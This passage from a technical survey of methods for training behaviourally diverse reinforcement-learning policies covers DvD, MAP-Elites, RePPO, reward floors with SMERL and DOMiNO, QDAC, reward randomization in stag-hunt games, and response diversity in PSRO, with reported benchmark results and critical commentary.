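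DvD-TD3 differed significantly from the other two (p < 0.05). Five agents without the diversity term did no better than one, so the gain seems to come from that term. But the result doesn't show that the five agents moved differently.

Two experiments test for distinct solutions, one with the Cheetah robot and one with the Ant. Each robot could earn reward by running forwards or backwards, and the researchers scored each population of three on both directions. DvD-ES learned to run in both directions with both robots. The plain evolution strategy learned to run backwards with the Cheetah but did badly forwards, and it learned nothing with the Ant. This is a fairly easy test of diversity, because there are only two solutions and they are opposites.

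DvD-ES did worse on the Cheetah with five agents than with three, probably because there are only two directions to run in. At least three of the five agents have to run the same way, and the determinant penalises them for it. Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest adapting the population size during training.

Seeking diversity can also hurt performance on tasks that have essentially one good solution. On four such control tasks, NSR-ES failed to train, often because it learned a good behaviour and then abandoned it for a novel one. DvD-ES lost little compared with the plain evolution strategy. With its diversity weight λ fixed at 0.5, DvD-ES did worse but still did well compared with NSR-ES, so its advantage over NSR-ES doesn't come only from adjusting the weight.

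### Trajectory diversity and MAP-Elites

Lupu and colleagues' trajectory diversity (TrajeDi) also trains a population jointly. Its objective is the policies' returns plus a multiple of the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their trajectory distributions. For n policies, this divergence is the average KL divergence of each policy's trajectory distribution from the mixture of all n, and it can't exceed log n.

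Duplicate policies reduce the divergence less than they reduce the determinant. Five deterministic policies with five different trajectories have a divergence of log 5, or 1.61. If two of them coincide, the divergence falls by 17 per cent to 1.33, whereas the determinant falls to zero. The divergence may therefore be better when the population is larger than the number of strategies, because it still rewards the remaining policies for being different. Without discounting, however, it gives no extra reward for differences beyond a single action.

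*Quality-diversity* methods come from evolutionary computation and collect good solutions across a range of behaviours that the designer specifies. The best known is MAP-Elites. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it divides the space of behavioural descriptors into cells and keeps the best policy found in each. The search repeats these steps:

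1. Pick a stored policy and change its parameters at random.
2. Run the new policy, and record its return and its descriptor.
3. Store it if its cell is empty or if it beats the policy already there.

In the invented level with an upper and a lower route, average height could be the descriptor. The two routes would then fall into different cells and never compete. Upper-coin and upper-end would share a cell and earn the same reward in training, so nothing in MAP-Elites would preserve both.

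In methods like NSR-ES, where each agent moves away from the others in turn, two agents can keep swapping behaviours without either improving. MAP-Elites prevents this through competition within cells, where a policy keeps its place until a better one with similar behaviour replaces it.

The main drawback is the number of cells. With ten divisions for each feature, two features give 100 cells and four give 10,000, and each cell may hold a large neural network. Later versions use irregular cells so that the designer can fix the number of cells. They also replace some of the random changes with policy gradients.

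### Repulsion between policies

Hedayatian and colleagues' method, Repulsive Population Policy Optimization (RePPO), uses descriptors but has no cells. It trains a fixed number of policies with PPO and pushes them apart when they behave alike. It starts from this objective:

S = Σᵢ fᵢ − Σᵢ﹤ⱼ √(fᵢfⱼ) exp( −‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / ℓ² )

Here fᵢ is the return of policy i and must be positive, bᵢ is the policy's descriptor, and ℓ sets how close two descriptors must be to interact. The penalty is largest for two good policies that behave alike. Two identical policies with return f together contribute 2f − f = f, the same as one policy.

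The descriptor has to be a sum or average of signals measured at each step, such as whether a foot is touching the ground. A policy gradient method can then treat these signals as extra rewards. Hedayatian and colleagues prove that following the gradient of S is equivalent to training policy k on the reward

W_k r + c_k · m

where r is the task reward, m is the list of signals, and W_k and c_k are weights that depend on the current population. The vector c_k points away from the descriptors of similar policies. If a policy's left foot is on the ground 60 per cent of the time and its neighbours' left feet are down 50 per cent of the time, the policy earns a little extra whenever that foot touches the ground.

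This reward fails when used exactly as derived. Three identical policies contribute 3f − 3f = 0 to S, and four contribute 4f − 6f = −2f, so one of four identical policies can raise S by performing worse. W_k is then negative, and the policy learns to lower its return. In tests on the Humanoid, the best policy in the population reached a return of only 282, compared with 8,336 when the researchers fixed W_k at 1.

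RePPO therefore fixes W_k at 1 and makes several other changes. It repeats this cycle:

1. Each policy plays some episodes, and the algorithm updates running averages of its return and descriptor.
2. The algorithm computes the push on each policy from its nearest neighbours (eight in most experiments) and limits the strength of the push.
3. Each policy takes a PPO step on the task reward plus the weighted signals, which the algorithm first rescales so that no signal dominates because of its units.

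Two policies with the same descriptor don't repel each other, because c_k contains the difference between their descriptors, which is zero. The repulsion is strongest at a moderate distance and fades when the policies are far apart.

### Results on simulated robots

Hedayatian and colleagues trained 32 policies on each of four simulated robots. The descriptor was the share of time each foot touches the ground. They compared RePPO with independent PPO runs and with several methods related to MAP-Elites, of which DCRL-ME was generally the strongest. They measured diversity with the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of different behaviours from the similarities between descriptors. The table gives the average return and Vendi Score over five runs.

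| Robot | RePPO | Independent PPO | DCRL-ME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,130 and 6.4 | 6,744 and 1.3 | 4,263 and 3.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,419 and 6.0 | 9,125 and 1.0 | 4,471 and 5.6 |
| Walker2D | 4,035 and 4.6 | 6,191 and 1.2 | 3,214 and 5.2 |
| Ant | 3,011 and 1.8 | 3,683 and 1.1 | 1,174 and 2.7 |

On each robot, the 32 independent runs converged on almost the same pattern of foot contact. RePPO found several patterns, and its best policy was within 7 per cent of the best independent one on every robot. But the average return fell by about half on the HalfCheetah, because many of the alternative gaits are slower.

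Hedayatian and colleagues rank the methods by average return times Vendi Score, and RePPO comes first on all four robots. By this measure, twice as many behaviours make up for half the return. Someone who wanted only near-optimal policies would probably choose the independent PPO runs for the HalfCheetah. It is unsurprising that RePPO's policies are more diverse than those from independent PPO, since RePPO trained on the same foot-contact signals that the Vendi Score uses.

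The scores leave out policies that earn less than 10 per cent of the best return on the task, or 25 per cent for the Ant. The researchers raised the minimum for the Ant after noticing that many policies from other methods stood nearly still with different legs in the air. Without a minimum, DCRL-ME's policies are far more diverse than RePPO's on this robot. The higher minimum seems reasonable, but only 12 of RePPO's 32 policies met it on average.

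Population size matters less in RePPO than in the DvD test on the Cheetah. With total experience fixed, raising the number of Humanoid policies from 8 to 32 increased the Vendi Score from 3.8 to 6.3. With 64 policies, the score reached 7.0, but the average return fell because each policy had half as much experience as with 32.

### Results from pixels

The Atari tests used screen images as input. Hedayatian and colleagues trained eight policies per game, and their descriptors mostly recorded where the agent plays.

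| Game | RePPO, average score and Vendi Score | Independent PPO, average score and Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 91 and 3.0 | 93 and 1.7 |
| Asterix | 2,939 and 4.0 | 2,945 and 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 1,855 and 4.3 | 1,469 and 1.5 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,088 and 3.4 | 2,215 and 2.3 |

Here diversity lowered scores little or not at all. In Seaquest, a submarine game, every independently trained policy patrolled near the sea floor. RePPO's policies spread over different depths, and in four of the five runs the best one stayed just below the surface and outscored every independent policy. The search therefore improved exploration as well as finding distinct strategies, though the designers had helped it by choosing depth as one of the two features to vary.

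The independent runs differed in horizontal position in Asterix, and in Ms. Pac-Man they differed in whether they cleared the left or right half of the maze first. Both games are horizontally symmetrical, so neither side gives more reward. This fits the earlier argument that a new random seed changes the arbitrary part of a solution. RePPO's policies also varied vertically, and some cleared the top half of the maze first, although the player starts at the bottom.

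The researchers also trained three of the robots from images, with 16 policies each. RePPO's Vendi Scores were between 1.9 and 4.2, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 for independent runs. Its average return was higher on the HalfCheetah and Walker2D but 37 per cent lower on the Humanoid, so learning from images doesn't make diversity free in general. (They also applied RePPO to language models.)

### Joint or sequential training

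Joint training can find combinations that a sequential search misses. Suppose the invented level has a middle route that earns 1, while the upper and lower routes earn 0.98 each. The middle route is about 2.5 units from each of the other two, and the upper and lower routes are 4.9 apart. If two policies must differ by at least 4, a joint search picks the upper and lower routes, for a total of 1.96. A sequential search picks the middle route first and then must reject the other two.

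Halving the threshold solves this. With a threshold of 2, the sequential search finds the middle route and then one of the others, for a total of 1.98. Fu and colleagues proved that this works whenever the distance is a metric. Any two policies in the joint solution are at least δ apart, so by the triangle inequality, no policy can be closer than δ/2 to both. Each policy that the sequential search picks therefore rules out at most one member of the joint solution. At step i, at least one of the joint solution's i best policies is still available, so the policy the search picks earns at least as much as the i-th best. However, the policies it finds may be only half as far apart.

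Fu and colleagues argue that sequential training is easier in practice. Ten policies trained jointly have to satisfy 45 pairwise constraints at once, while a sequential search never faces more than nine. They tested both approaches on a plane with several landmarks, where reaching any landmark earns 1, and trained as many policies as there were landmarks:

| Landmarks | Found by joint training | Found by sequential training |
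|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 4.5 |

These are averages over six runs. Fu and colleagues explain that the sequential search could train for longer and with more random exploration, while joint training converged only with little exploration. They also trained SIPO's policies jointly in the football scenario with three attackers, where the average number of strategies fell only from 3.0 to 2.7. DvD found 3.0 there, as many as sequential SIPO. In the two scenarios with eleven players per team, both joint methods needed more than the 24 gigabytes of graphics memory available.

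Training ten policies sequentially can take much longer than training a population of ten in parallel, even with the same total amount of experience, because each run has to wait for the previous one to finish. However, sequential training does not require choosing the number of policies in advance.

The evidence against joint training mostly concerns methods that use a separate constraint for every pair of policies. Hedayatian and colleagues used RePPO to train 32 policies at once, which would have required 496 pairwise constraints. RePPO instead pushes each policy a limited amount away from a few neighbours. They didn't compare it with RSPO or SIPO, so it's unclear which would find more strategies. Unlike RSPO, RePPO also needs a designer to choose the descriptors.

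## Seeking differences while holding reward near its maximum

RePPO found several gaits for the HalfCheetah, but on average they earned only about half as much as the ordinary one. A search can rule out such losses by reversing the problem that RSPO and SIPO solve. Those methods maximise return and require a minimum difference. The reverse is to maximise difference and require a minimum return:

maximise Diversity(π₁, …, πₙ), subject to J(πᵢ) ≥ αv* for every policy πᵢ

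where v* is the return of the best policy and α is a fraction between 0 and 1. This requirement is the *near-optimality constraint*, or reward floor. The designer no longer has to say how different the policies must be, only how much return they may give up.

### What a floor lets through

In the invented level with a coin at its right-hand end, an agent that arrives n steps later than the fastest one earns 0.99ⁿ of the best return if γ = 0.99. The choice of α therefore sets the longest detour that qualifies:

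| α | Floor, if the best return is 1 | Longest detour that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 2 extra steps |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 5 extra steps |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 extra steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 68 extra steps |

The same α can mean something quite different in another task. With γ = 0.9, a floor of 0.9 allows one extra step, and without discounting it allows a detour of any length. Because the floor applies to the expected return, it also admits unreliable policies. At α = 0.9, an agent that takes the fastest route in 90 per cent of episodes and gets stuck in the rest qualifies. (Policies that head for the right-hand end instead of the coin earn full reward in training and pass any floor.)

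A floor set as a fraction of the best return can be too lenient when every competent policy collects much of the same reward. In the DvD tests, the Humanoid could earn 5,000 by standing still, and the best agents reached about 6,091. Standing still would therefore meet a floor of 80 per cent of the best return, which is 4,873. A fractional floor also fails when returns are negative. If the best return is −100, a floor of 0.9 times that is −90, which no policy can reach. A floor at a fixed distance ε below the best return, v* − ε, still works with negative returns.

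### SMERL: a bonus that applies only above the floor

Structured Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning (SMERL), which Kumar, Kumar and colleagues introduced in *One Solution is Not All You Need* (2020), stores all its policies in one network. The network receives the state and a *latent code* z, a label such as a number from 1 to 5, and each code produces a different policy. Training works as follows:

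1. An ordinary agent trains with SAC. Its return, R*, serves as the estimate of the best possible return.
2. At the start of each episode, the algorithm picks a code at random and keeps it until the episode ends.
3. A second network, the *discriminator*, learns to guess the code from the states that the agent visits.
4. The agent always receives the task reward. If its return is at least R* − ε, it also receives a bonus for visiting states that reveal its code.

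The bonus is log q(z|s) − log p(z), where q(z|s) is the probability the discriminator gives the correct code and p(z) is the probability of picking that code. With five equally likely codes, p(z) is 0.2. The bonus is zero in a state that is equally likely to have come from any of the five policies, and it rises to log 5, or about 1.61, when q(z|s) is 1. After that, moving the policies further apart does not increase the bonus.

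The bonus comes from DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), a method for unsupervised skill discovery that Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. DIAYN gives the agent no task reward, so its policies are easy to tell apart but only occasionally solve a task.

Kumar and colleagues tested SMERL on three simulated robots with five codes each. After training, they put an obstacle in the robot's way, pushed one of its joints for a few steps, or switched off some of its motors for up to 100 steps. They ran each of the five policies for one episode in the new conditions, then ran the one with the highest return five more times. Over three seeds, SMERL did at least as well as SAC on every robot and every kind of change, even when SAC also had five policies to choose from. Adding the DIAYN bonus to the task reward at all times usually did worse than SMERL, but did better when the Walker's motors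 failed.

The next table shows how much the choice of policy matters for the HalfCheetah, which had to reach a goal. Each policy's return is minus its total distance from the goal, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Force on the joint | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in training) | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
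| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

Policy 5 performed best under training conditions but second worst at a force of 300. Policy 3, which had the lowest return in training, performed best at a force of 500. All five policies failed at 900.

Switching helped much less elsewhere. Policy 5 stayed the best for the HalfCheetah at every obstacle height. The Walker's best policy in training stayed the best under forces up to 50. With obstacles, switching to another policy raised the Walker's return by at most 23 per cent. These figures come from one training run per robot. Kumar and colleagues also chose the bonus weight and ε by testing on the HalfCheetah with an obstacle, so the settings were not entirely independent of the tests.

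SMERL's floor is not strict either, because a policy that falls below it loses the bonus but nothing else forces its return back up. ε was set to a tenth of SAC's return, yet policy 3's return of −133 is nearly twice as far from zero as policy 5's.

According to the paper, SMERL should be able to handle a change if the best policy for the changed environment was within ε of the best return in training and produces the same trajectories in both settings. A new obstacle that blocks the shortest path but leaves a slightly longer one open meets both conditions. But the proof requires at least as many codes as there are deterministic near-optimal policies. Differences in behavior that barely affect return can alone produce hundreds of such policies, so the proof provides little assurance for a network with five codes.

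### DOMiNO: shifting weight between reward and diversity

SMERL's bonus switches on or off at the floor and has a fixed weight that someone has to tune. DOMiNO (Diversity Optimization Maintaining Near Optimality), the method of Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, adjusts the weight during training. It also keeps all its policies in one network and trains them together. The first policy receives only the task reward, and its return is the estimate of v*. Every other policy receives a mixture:

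r = w r_task + (1 − w) r_div

Each of these policies has its own Lagrange multiplier, which determines its weight w, between 0 and 1. Suppose the first policy earns 1,000 and α is 0.9, so the floor is 900. If another policy earns 950, its w falls and its training emphasizes diversity more. If its return drops to 850, w rises again. SIPO instead adjusts its multipliers according to whether a policy is far enough from the earlier ones.

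The diversity reward uses expected features ψ, here averages of joint positions and velocities. For policy i, whose nearest neighbour by this measure is policy j, the reward in a state with features φ is

r_div = φ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

If policy i has an average body height of 1.2, its nearest neighbour has one of 1.0, and they match in everything else, policy i receives 0.2 times its current height at every step. This reward favours standing taller, which widens the gap. If policy i is also its neighbour's nearest neighbour, the neighbour receives −0.2 times its own height, which favours crouching.

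A second version sets a target distance ℓ₀ by multiplying this reward by 1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³, where ℓ is the current distance to the nearest neighbour. The factor is 0.875 at half the target distance, zero at the target, and −7 at twice the target, which pulls the policies back together.

Zahavy and colleagues ran most of their tests on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots. With α = 0.9, they trained ten policies to make a two-legged walker stand. These included standing on both legs, standing on either leg with the other lifted forwards or backwards, spreading the legs, and stamping. The method also found varied ways for a simulated dog with 38 controls to stand and walk.

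The floor worked as intended in these tests. For a given α, the policies earned about the same return regardless of the set's size. Larger sets had smaller distances between nearest neighbours, as expected when more policies share the same space. Lowering α usually increased diversity, but not always in the walker's walking task. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that there may be fewer stable ways to half-walk than to walk. They also suggest that the multipliers push returns almost exactly to the floor, and that a lower floor doesn't guarantee more variety at that level. If so, a designer who sets α to 0.5 may get policies that walk half as well as they could, even where an equally distinctive gait would earn more.

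A fixed mixture of task reward and diversity was hard to control because changing its weight made the result jump from high return with little diversity to low return with high diversity. SMERL's rule for applying the bonus, combined with DOMiNO's diversity reward, found some equally good sets of ten policies. But the weight that worked for sets of ten produced no diversity in sets of other sizes.

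In tests under changed conditions, each of DOMiNO's ten policies ran for ten trial episodes, and the best one then ran for 40 more. The changes included altered body and physics settings and a motor failure that repeatedly disabled two joints. DOMiNO matched an ordinary agent when the changes were small, but its return was 1.5 to 2 times as high when they were large, averaged over 20 training seeds. All the methods still lost return as the changes grew, so that ratio is partly due to the ordinary agent's low return.

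Ten policies trained in the same way on task reward alone did no better than one, apparently because they all learned the same behaviour, so having ten policies to choose from doesn't explain the advantage. The multipliers may not explain it either, because SMERL's rule performed about as well once its weight was well chosen. DOMiNO's practical benefit is that it removes the need to find that weight. Finding it was difficult here because the weight that looked best in the original task was 0.5, while the best under changed conditions was 1.

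### Strategies that local exploration misses

A reward floor and a diversity reward help only if the agent finds different strategies. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) argue in *Trajectory First* that finding them is much harder in manipulation, where a robot arm has to move objects, than in walking. A walking robot can change its gait gradually and keep most of its reward. An object doesn't move until the robot touches it, so small changes to the arm's path usually don't affect the object.

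Suppose an arm can press a button with its hand or its elbow, and either earns a reward of 1. Halfway between the two movements, the arm misses the button and earns nothing. A policy that starts with the hand and drifts towards the elbow therefore falls below any reward floor on the way. Its multiplier then shifts the weight back to the task reward, so the policy keeps using the hand.

Braun and colleagues used DOMiNO, a method designed to find diverse policies, to train five policies to press a button. In many runs, all five used the same part of the robot. The part varied between runs with different seeds, so a few separate runs of ordinary training might have found more ways to press the button than one run of DOMiNO. In a maze with collision penalties, most of DOMiNO's policies took the safe routes round the outside. Training with DIAYN first didn't solve the problem. When the task was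 to push a cube, DIAYN's policies moved the hand to clearly different places, but the cube moved in only one recorded episode.

Their alternative searches for movements before it trains any policies. The first stage represents a whole movement as a smooth curve with a few control points. An evolutionary algorithm changes these points to find varied movements that satisfy the reward floor. Moving one control point shifts a whole stretch of the path, so the search can jump from one kind of contact to another. These movements are fixed in advance and can't respond if the cube slips, so the second stage trains DOMiNO policies that react to the current state, using equal amounts of new experience and data from the best movements.

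Across four tasks and five seeds, the two-stage method produced 1.5 times as much diversity as the strongest alternative, with similar returns and the same total experience. The diversity score uses squared distances, so the distances were only about 1.2 times as large. The button test is more concrete evidence for the argument. When the experimenters raised the collision penalty, DOMiNO's policies avoided the button altogether and earned almost nothing, while all the two-stage method's policies still pressed it.

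The second stage still needed a diversity reward, because the policies became alike when they trained on the varied movements without one. For the reward floor, Braun and colleagues set v* to the highest return any policy had reached so far, which worked better than following the first policy's fluctuating return. But starting v* at the best return from the first stage made the results worse. They explain that a low floor early in training gives the policies time to separate before the reward requirement becomes strict.

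### Fixing the behaviour instead of the reward

*Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (QDAC), by Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues (2024), has no reward floor. A designer chooses some features, and the agent learns to produce any requested average of them while earning as much as it can:

maximise J(π_z), subject to ‖ψ(π_z) − z‖ ≤ δ

Here z is the requested behaviour, ψ(π_z) is the average of the features under the policy for z, and δ is the permitted error. For a two-legged robot, z = (0.1, 0.6) could mean that the first foot touches the ground 10 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent. The algorithm then looks for the fastest, most efficient way to move with that pattern.

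The algorithm has to compare the average with the request, because penalising the error at each step can favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose the request is for a foot to be down 60 per cent of the time. At each step, the error is 0.4 if the foot is down and 0.6 if it is up. Following the request exactly gives an average error of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, but keeping the foot down all the time gives only 0.4. A version of QDAC with this penalty could only keep each foot always up or always down. The full method trains one network to predict future reward and another to predict future features. A multiplier then shifts weight towards the features when the predicted features are too far from the request, and towards reward otherwise.

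Grillotti and colleagues report that their method, QDAC, produced 15 per cent more diverse behaviours and 38 per cent higher performance than other methods on six walking and running tasks. Those figures don't include DOMiNO or SMERL, which can't follow requests for a specific behaviour. Tests under changed conditions include both, and QDAC's results there were mixed. One version of QDAC kept a humanoid walking with its left knee completely disabled, earning a return above 5,000, and another cleared higher hurdles than any competitor. But DOMiNO did slightly better than QDAC when gravity changed, and PPGA, an evolutionary method that uses PPO, beat QDAC on both the knee and gravity tests.

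QDAC can also learn behaviours that conflict with the task. It learned to move backwards on request even though the reward was for moving forwards. A high reward floor would exclude this behaviour. One could apply a floor after training and discard the behaviours that earn too little, but the training spent on them would be wasted. Like other methods that rely on hand-picked features, QDAC can't find a kind of difference that nobody thought to request.

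### Whether a floor excludes too much

Zhou and colleagues object that a reward floor can be a problem in games with several agents, because equilibria can have very different payoffs. Suppose each player in a stag hunt gets 5 for a shared stag and 1 for a hare. A floor of α = 0.9 requires a reward of 4.5, which excludes the equilibrium where both hunt hare. Admitting that equilibrium requires an α of 0.2 or lower, but the floor then also admits a pair who catch a stag in one episode out of five and otherwise do nothing. This pair is not in equilibrium, because either player could gain by catching hares in the idle episodes. Both pairs earn an average of 1 per player, so no value of α separates them. RSPO has no floor and tries to find policies that are local optima, which suits someone who wants to know how a game might turn out.

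The objection to a reward floor is weaker when there is only one agent. A low-reward equilibrium in a game can persist because no player can do better by changing strategy alone, but a single agent doesn't need anyone else to change. If one robot gait earns a fifth of the reward of another, the designer will usually want the better one, and a floor removes the worse one so that nobody has to review it.

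Even with one agent, a policy with a low training return can still be useful. The HalfCheetah's policy 3 did worst in normal conditions and best under a force of 500, so a stricter floor on return could have removed the policy the robot needed under that force. A floor can also exclude mediocre strategies that ordinary training might settle on, which matters if the aim is to list what an agent could have learned. Whether the aim is robustness or such a list, α should be low enough to keep policies that nobody would choose under training conditions.

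## Reward randomization and multiple equilibria in games

Training several agents in a game often ends in a poor equilibrium even when a much better one exists, and new random seeds may not help. Reward randomization instead trains the agents under several altered reward functions, at least one of which may make the better equilibrium easy to reach.

### The stag hunt in numbers

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, give these example payoffs for a two-player stag hunt:

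| A player's choice | Payoff if the partner hunts stag | Payoff if the partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | −10 |
| Hare | 3 | 1 |

If both players hunt stag, one who switches to hare gets 3 instead of 4. If both hunt hare, one who switches to stag gets −10 instead of 1. Neither player gains by switching alone, so both outcomes are Nash equilibria, although each player's reward is four times as high when both hunt stag.

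If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 4p − 10(1 − p) = 14p − 10 on average, and hunting hare earns 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. The two are equal when p = 11/12, so hunting stag earns more on average only if the partner hunts stag more than about 92 per cent of the time.

If the other player hunts stag with probability p, the expected payoff of hunting stag minus that of hunting hare is 12p − 11. Policy gradient raises a player's stag probability when this difference is positive and lowers it when it is negative. Untrained networks that pick both actions equally often give p = 0.5, so the difference is −5 and both players start to favour hare. This lowers p, which gives each player even less reason to hunt stag.

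Random starting probabilities help little. With very small steps, training reaches the stag equilibrium only if the two starting probabilities average more than 11/12, which happens in 1 start out of 72. Tang and colleagues prove an upper bound on this chance for any stag hunt:

1 − 1/(1 + ε)², where ε = (a − b)/(d − c)

A player receives a when both hunt stag, b for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, c for hunting stag while the partner hunts hare, and d when both hunt hare. Only c changes in the next table.

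| Payoff for hunting stag alone | Partner's stag probability needed | Upper bound on success | Chance with very small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 86% | 27% | 4.1% |
| −10 | 92% | 16% | 1.4% |
| −20 | 95% | 9% | 0.4% |
| −100 | 99% | 2% | 0.02% |

Tang and colleagues also ran PPO with values of c from −5 to −100, using ten seeds for each. PPO rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and did so less often as c fell.

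### Training on altered payoffs

Changing the payoffs can remove the risk of hunting stag. If each player receives 4 when both hunt stag and 0 otherwise, hunting stag is never worse than hunting hare, so both learn to hunt stag. When they return to the original game with these policies, neither gains by switching to hare, because the other always hunts stag.

Reward-randomized policy gradient (RPG), the method of Tang and colleagues, works as follows:

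1. Draw several altered versions of the reward.
2. Train a separate pair of policies under each version.
3. Evaluate every pair in the original game and pick the best.
4. Fine-tune that pair on the original reward, if necessary.

Evaluating policies in the original game matters because many altered rewards produce bad policies. In a ten-round stag hunt where hunting stag alone gave a reward of −50, ordinary training earned the two players a combined 20, the return for always hunting hare. In the original game, policies trained with a reward only for hunting stag together earned 74.8 out of a possible 80, while those trained with a reward for choosing different animals earned −470.

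Fine-tuning matters because the best pair of policies may not be an equilibrium under the original reward. At first, only the network that predicts future return is retrained, because it learned its predictions from the altered reward.

Tang and colleagues prove that if each of the four payoffs is uniformly random between −1 and 1, N draws find the stag equilibrium with probability at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ. This slightly overstates the odds, because the proof counts a draw as successful if both players' probabilities of choosing stag rise at first. In some altered games, each player does best by choosing the opposite of its partner, so the two end up choosing different actions. If only draws that end with both players hunting stag count as successes, the failure rate is 0.625 per draw. Ten draws then succeed about 99 per cent of the time, while ordinary training with the payoffs in the first table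 would need about 330 random restarts to match that.

The number of draws doesn't depend on how risky the original game is. But the number is small partly because the game has only two actions and four payoffs, so a random draw often favours joint stag hunting. In a game with many kinds of reward, a random draw may be much less likely to favour any particular strategy.

### Which parts of the reward to vary

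Larger games have no small payoff table, so RPG writes the reward as a weighted sum of features:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The features φ record events, and the weights w set the reward for each event. In Monster-Hunt, the features are catching the monster together, eating an apple and meeting the monster alone. The original weights are [5, 2, −2], and RPG draws new weights between −5 and 5.

The designer therefore has to know which events affect the reward and be able to change how much each one is worth. Tang and colleagues argue that almost all games designed by people have a reward of this form. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* argues, however, that specifying the range of rewards takes extra work and may be impractical in complex environments. RSPO needs only the reward that the task returns.

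### Results in grid games and Agar.io

In Monster-Hunt, RPG consistently learned to have both agents chase the monster together, and it achieved higher reward than six alternatives, including shared rewards and exploration bonuses. The weights [5, 0, 2] reward an agent even for meeting the monster alone. Training with these weights usually produced a pair that waited in a corner and only occasionally a pair that chased the monster, but the full procedure with fine-tuning always produced a pair that chased it. In Escalation, removing the penalty for being left alone on the light was enough to produce full cooperation.

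Agar.io is an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Tang and colleagues used two learning agents and five scripted opponents that try to escape. The agents catch more opponents by working together, but the larger agent can eat its partner. The researchers varied the bonus for eating the partner and how much the agents shared their reward. The table gives averages over three seeds for a version in which agents lose no reward when eaten.

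| Training | Reward | Catches near the partner | Times eating the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of several ordinary runs | 3.3 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Shared reward, full bonus | 4.6 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Shared reward, no bonus | 5.1 | 2.33 | 0.35 |
| Separate rewards, no bonus | 6.0 | 1.60 | 0.52 |
| RPG, fine-tuned from the row above | 8.9 | 2.04 | 0.90 |

The altered rewards produced some unexpected strategies. With a shared reward and full bonus, the smaller agent waited in a corner for its partner to eat it. With half the bonus, agents sometimes took turns splitting off part of their mass and feeding it to each other. The best pair hunted together and also exchanged mass in this way.

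The advantage was smaller when agents lost reward for losing mass. In that setting, RPG earned 4.3, while the best of several ordinary runs earned 3.8. Policies trained on the best altered reward also earned 3.8 before fine-tuning, so altering the reward did not by itself beat running ordinary training several times. The experiments used at most five sets of weights, all round numbers, which is closer to testing a few hand-picked options than to a random search.

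Tang and colleagues also trained one network that took the reward weights as an input. It behaved almost the same whatever the weights were, which supports training separate policies.

The policies can also serve as practice partners for an agent that has to adapt. In Agar.io, Tang and colleagues replaced a competitive partner with a cooperative one halfway through the episode. The adaptive agent then earned 2.5, compared with 3.6 for a specialist in cooperation and 1.1 for a specialist in competition. It was less reliable in the ten-round stag hunt. With a partner who always hunted hare, the adaptive agent still hunted stag in 3.6 rounds on average, losing 50 in each. The number of such rounds varied widely between runs.

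### Response diversity in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and a player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, so there is no better equilibrium to find. A player may still need several policies, because policies can beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Liu and colleagues describe each policy by its payoffs against a set of opponents. The *response diversity* of a new policy is the squared distance between its list of payoffs and the closest list that some mixture of the existing policies could achieve. In rock-paper-scissors, the payoffs against rock, paper and scissors are:

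- Rock: (0, −1, 1)
- Paper: (1, 0, −1)
- Scissors: (−1, 1, 0)

If a player already has rock and scissors, the mixture with payoffs closest to paper's uses each half the time and has payoffs of (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The response diversity of paper is 1.5² + 0² + 1.5² = 4.5. A policy that mixes rock and scissors scores zero, as does one that plays rock with an extra movement that doesn't affect the payoffs.

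The result depends on the opponents. If the only opponent plays rock, paper earns 1, scissors −1 and rock 0. A player with paper and scissors can match rock's payoff by mixing them equally, so rock would not count as new.

Liu and colleagues add this measure to policy space response oracles (PSRO), a method that keeps a pool of policies for each player. PSRO finds an equilibrium mixture of the existing policies, trains a new policy against the opponent's mixture, and adds it to the pool. Their version trains the new policy to maximise

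return + λ₁ × behavioural diversity + λ₂ × response diversity

The algorithm estimates behavioural diversity, defined as the difference in state-action occupancy, by training a network to copy the output of a fixed random network on state-action pairs from earlier play. The trained network's errors tend to be larger on unfamiliar pairs, so the algorithm uses the error as an intrinsic reward for the new policy.

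For response diversity, the algorithm calculates which payoff changes would move the new policy furthest from mixtures of existing policies. This can mean training the new policy to do worse against some opponents, so Liu and colleagues train for return and behavioural diversity first, then for response diversity.

On a table of results between 888 policies from AlphaStar, a StarCraft II project, the method achieved the lowest *exploitability*, the total amount that players could gain by switching to their best responses. It also had the largest goal difference against the built-in opponents in simulated football.

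The results were weaker in a game where players pick points on a plane. Exploitability (×100) was 13.26 with both kinds of diversity and 13.21 with neither, a difference well within the noise. It rose to 41.1 with behavioural diversity alone, so a more varied pool can be much easier to beat.

Liu and colleagues argue that exploitability can be a misleading measure of a pool. If one player has rock, paper and scissors and the other has only rock, the first plays paper, which scissors would beat. This makes the first player exploitable, even though its pool contains all three moves. Liu and colleagues propose *population effectivity*, the payoff that the best mixture of a pool can guarantee against any opponent. By this measure, using both kinds of diversity helped slightly in the game on the plane.

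### Conventions that fail together

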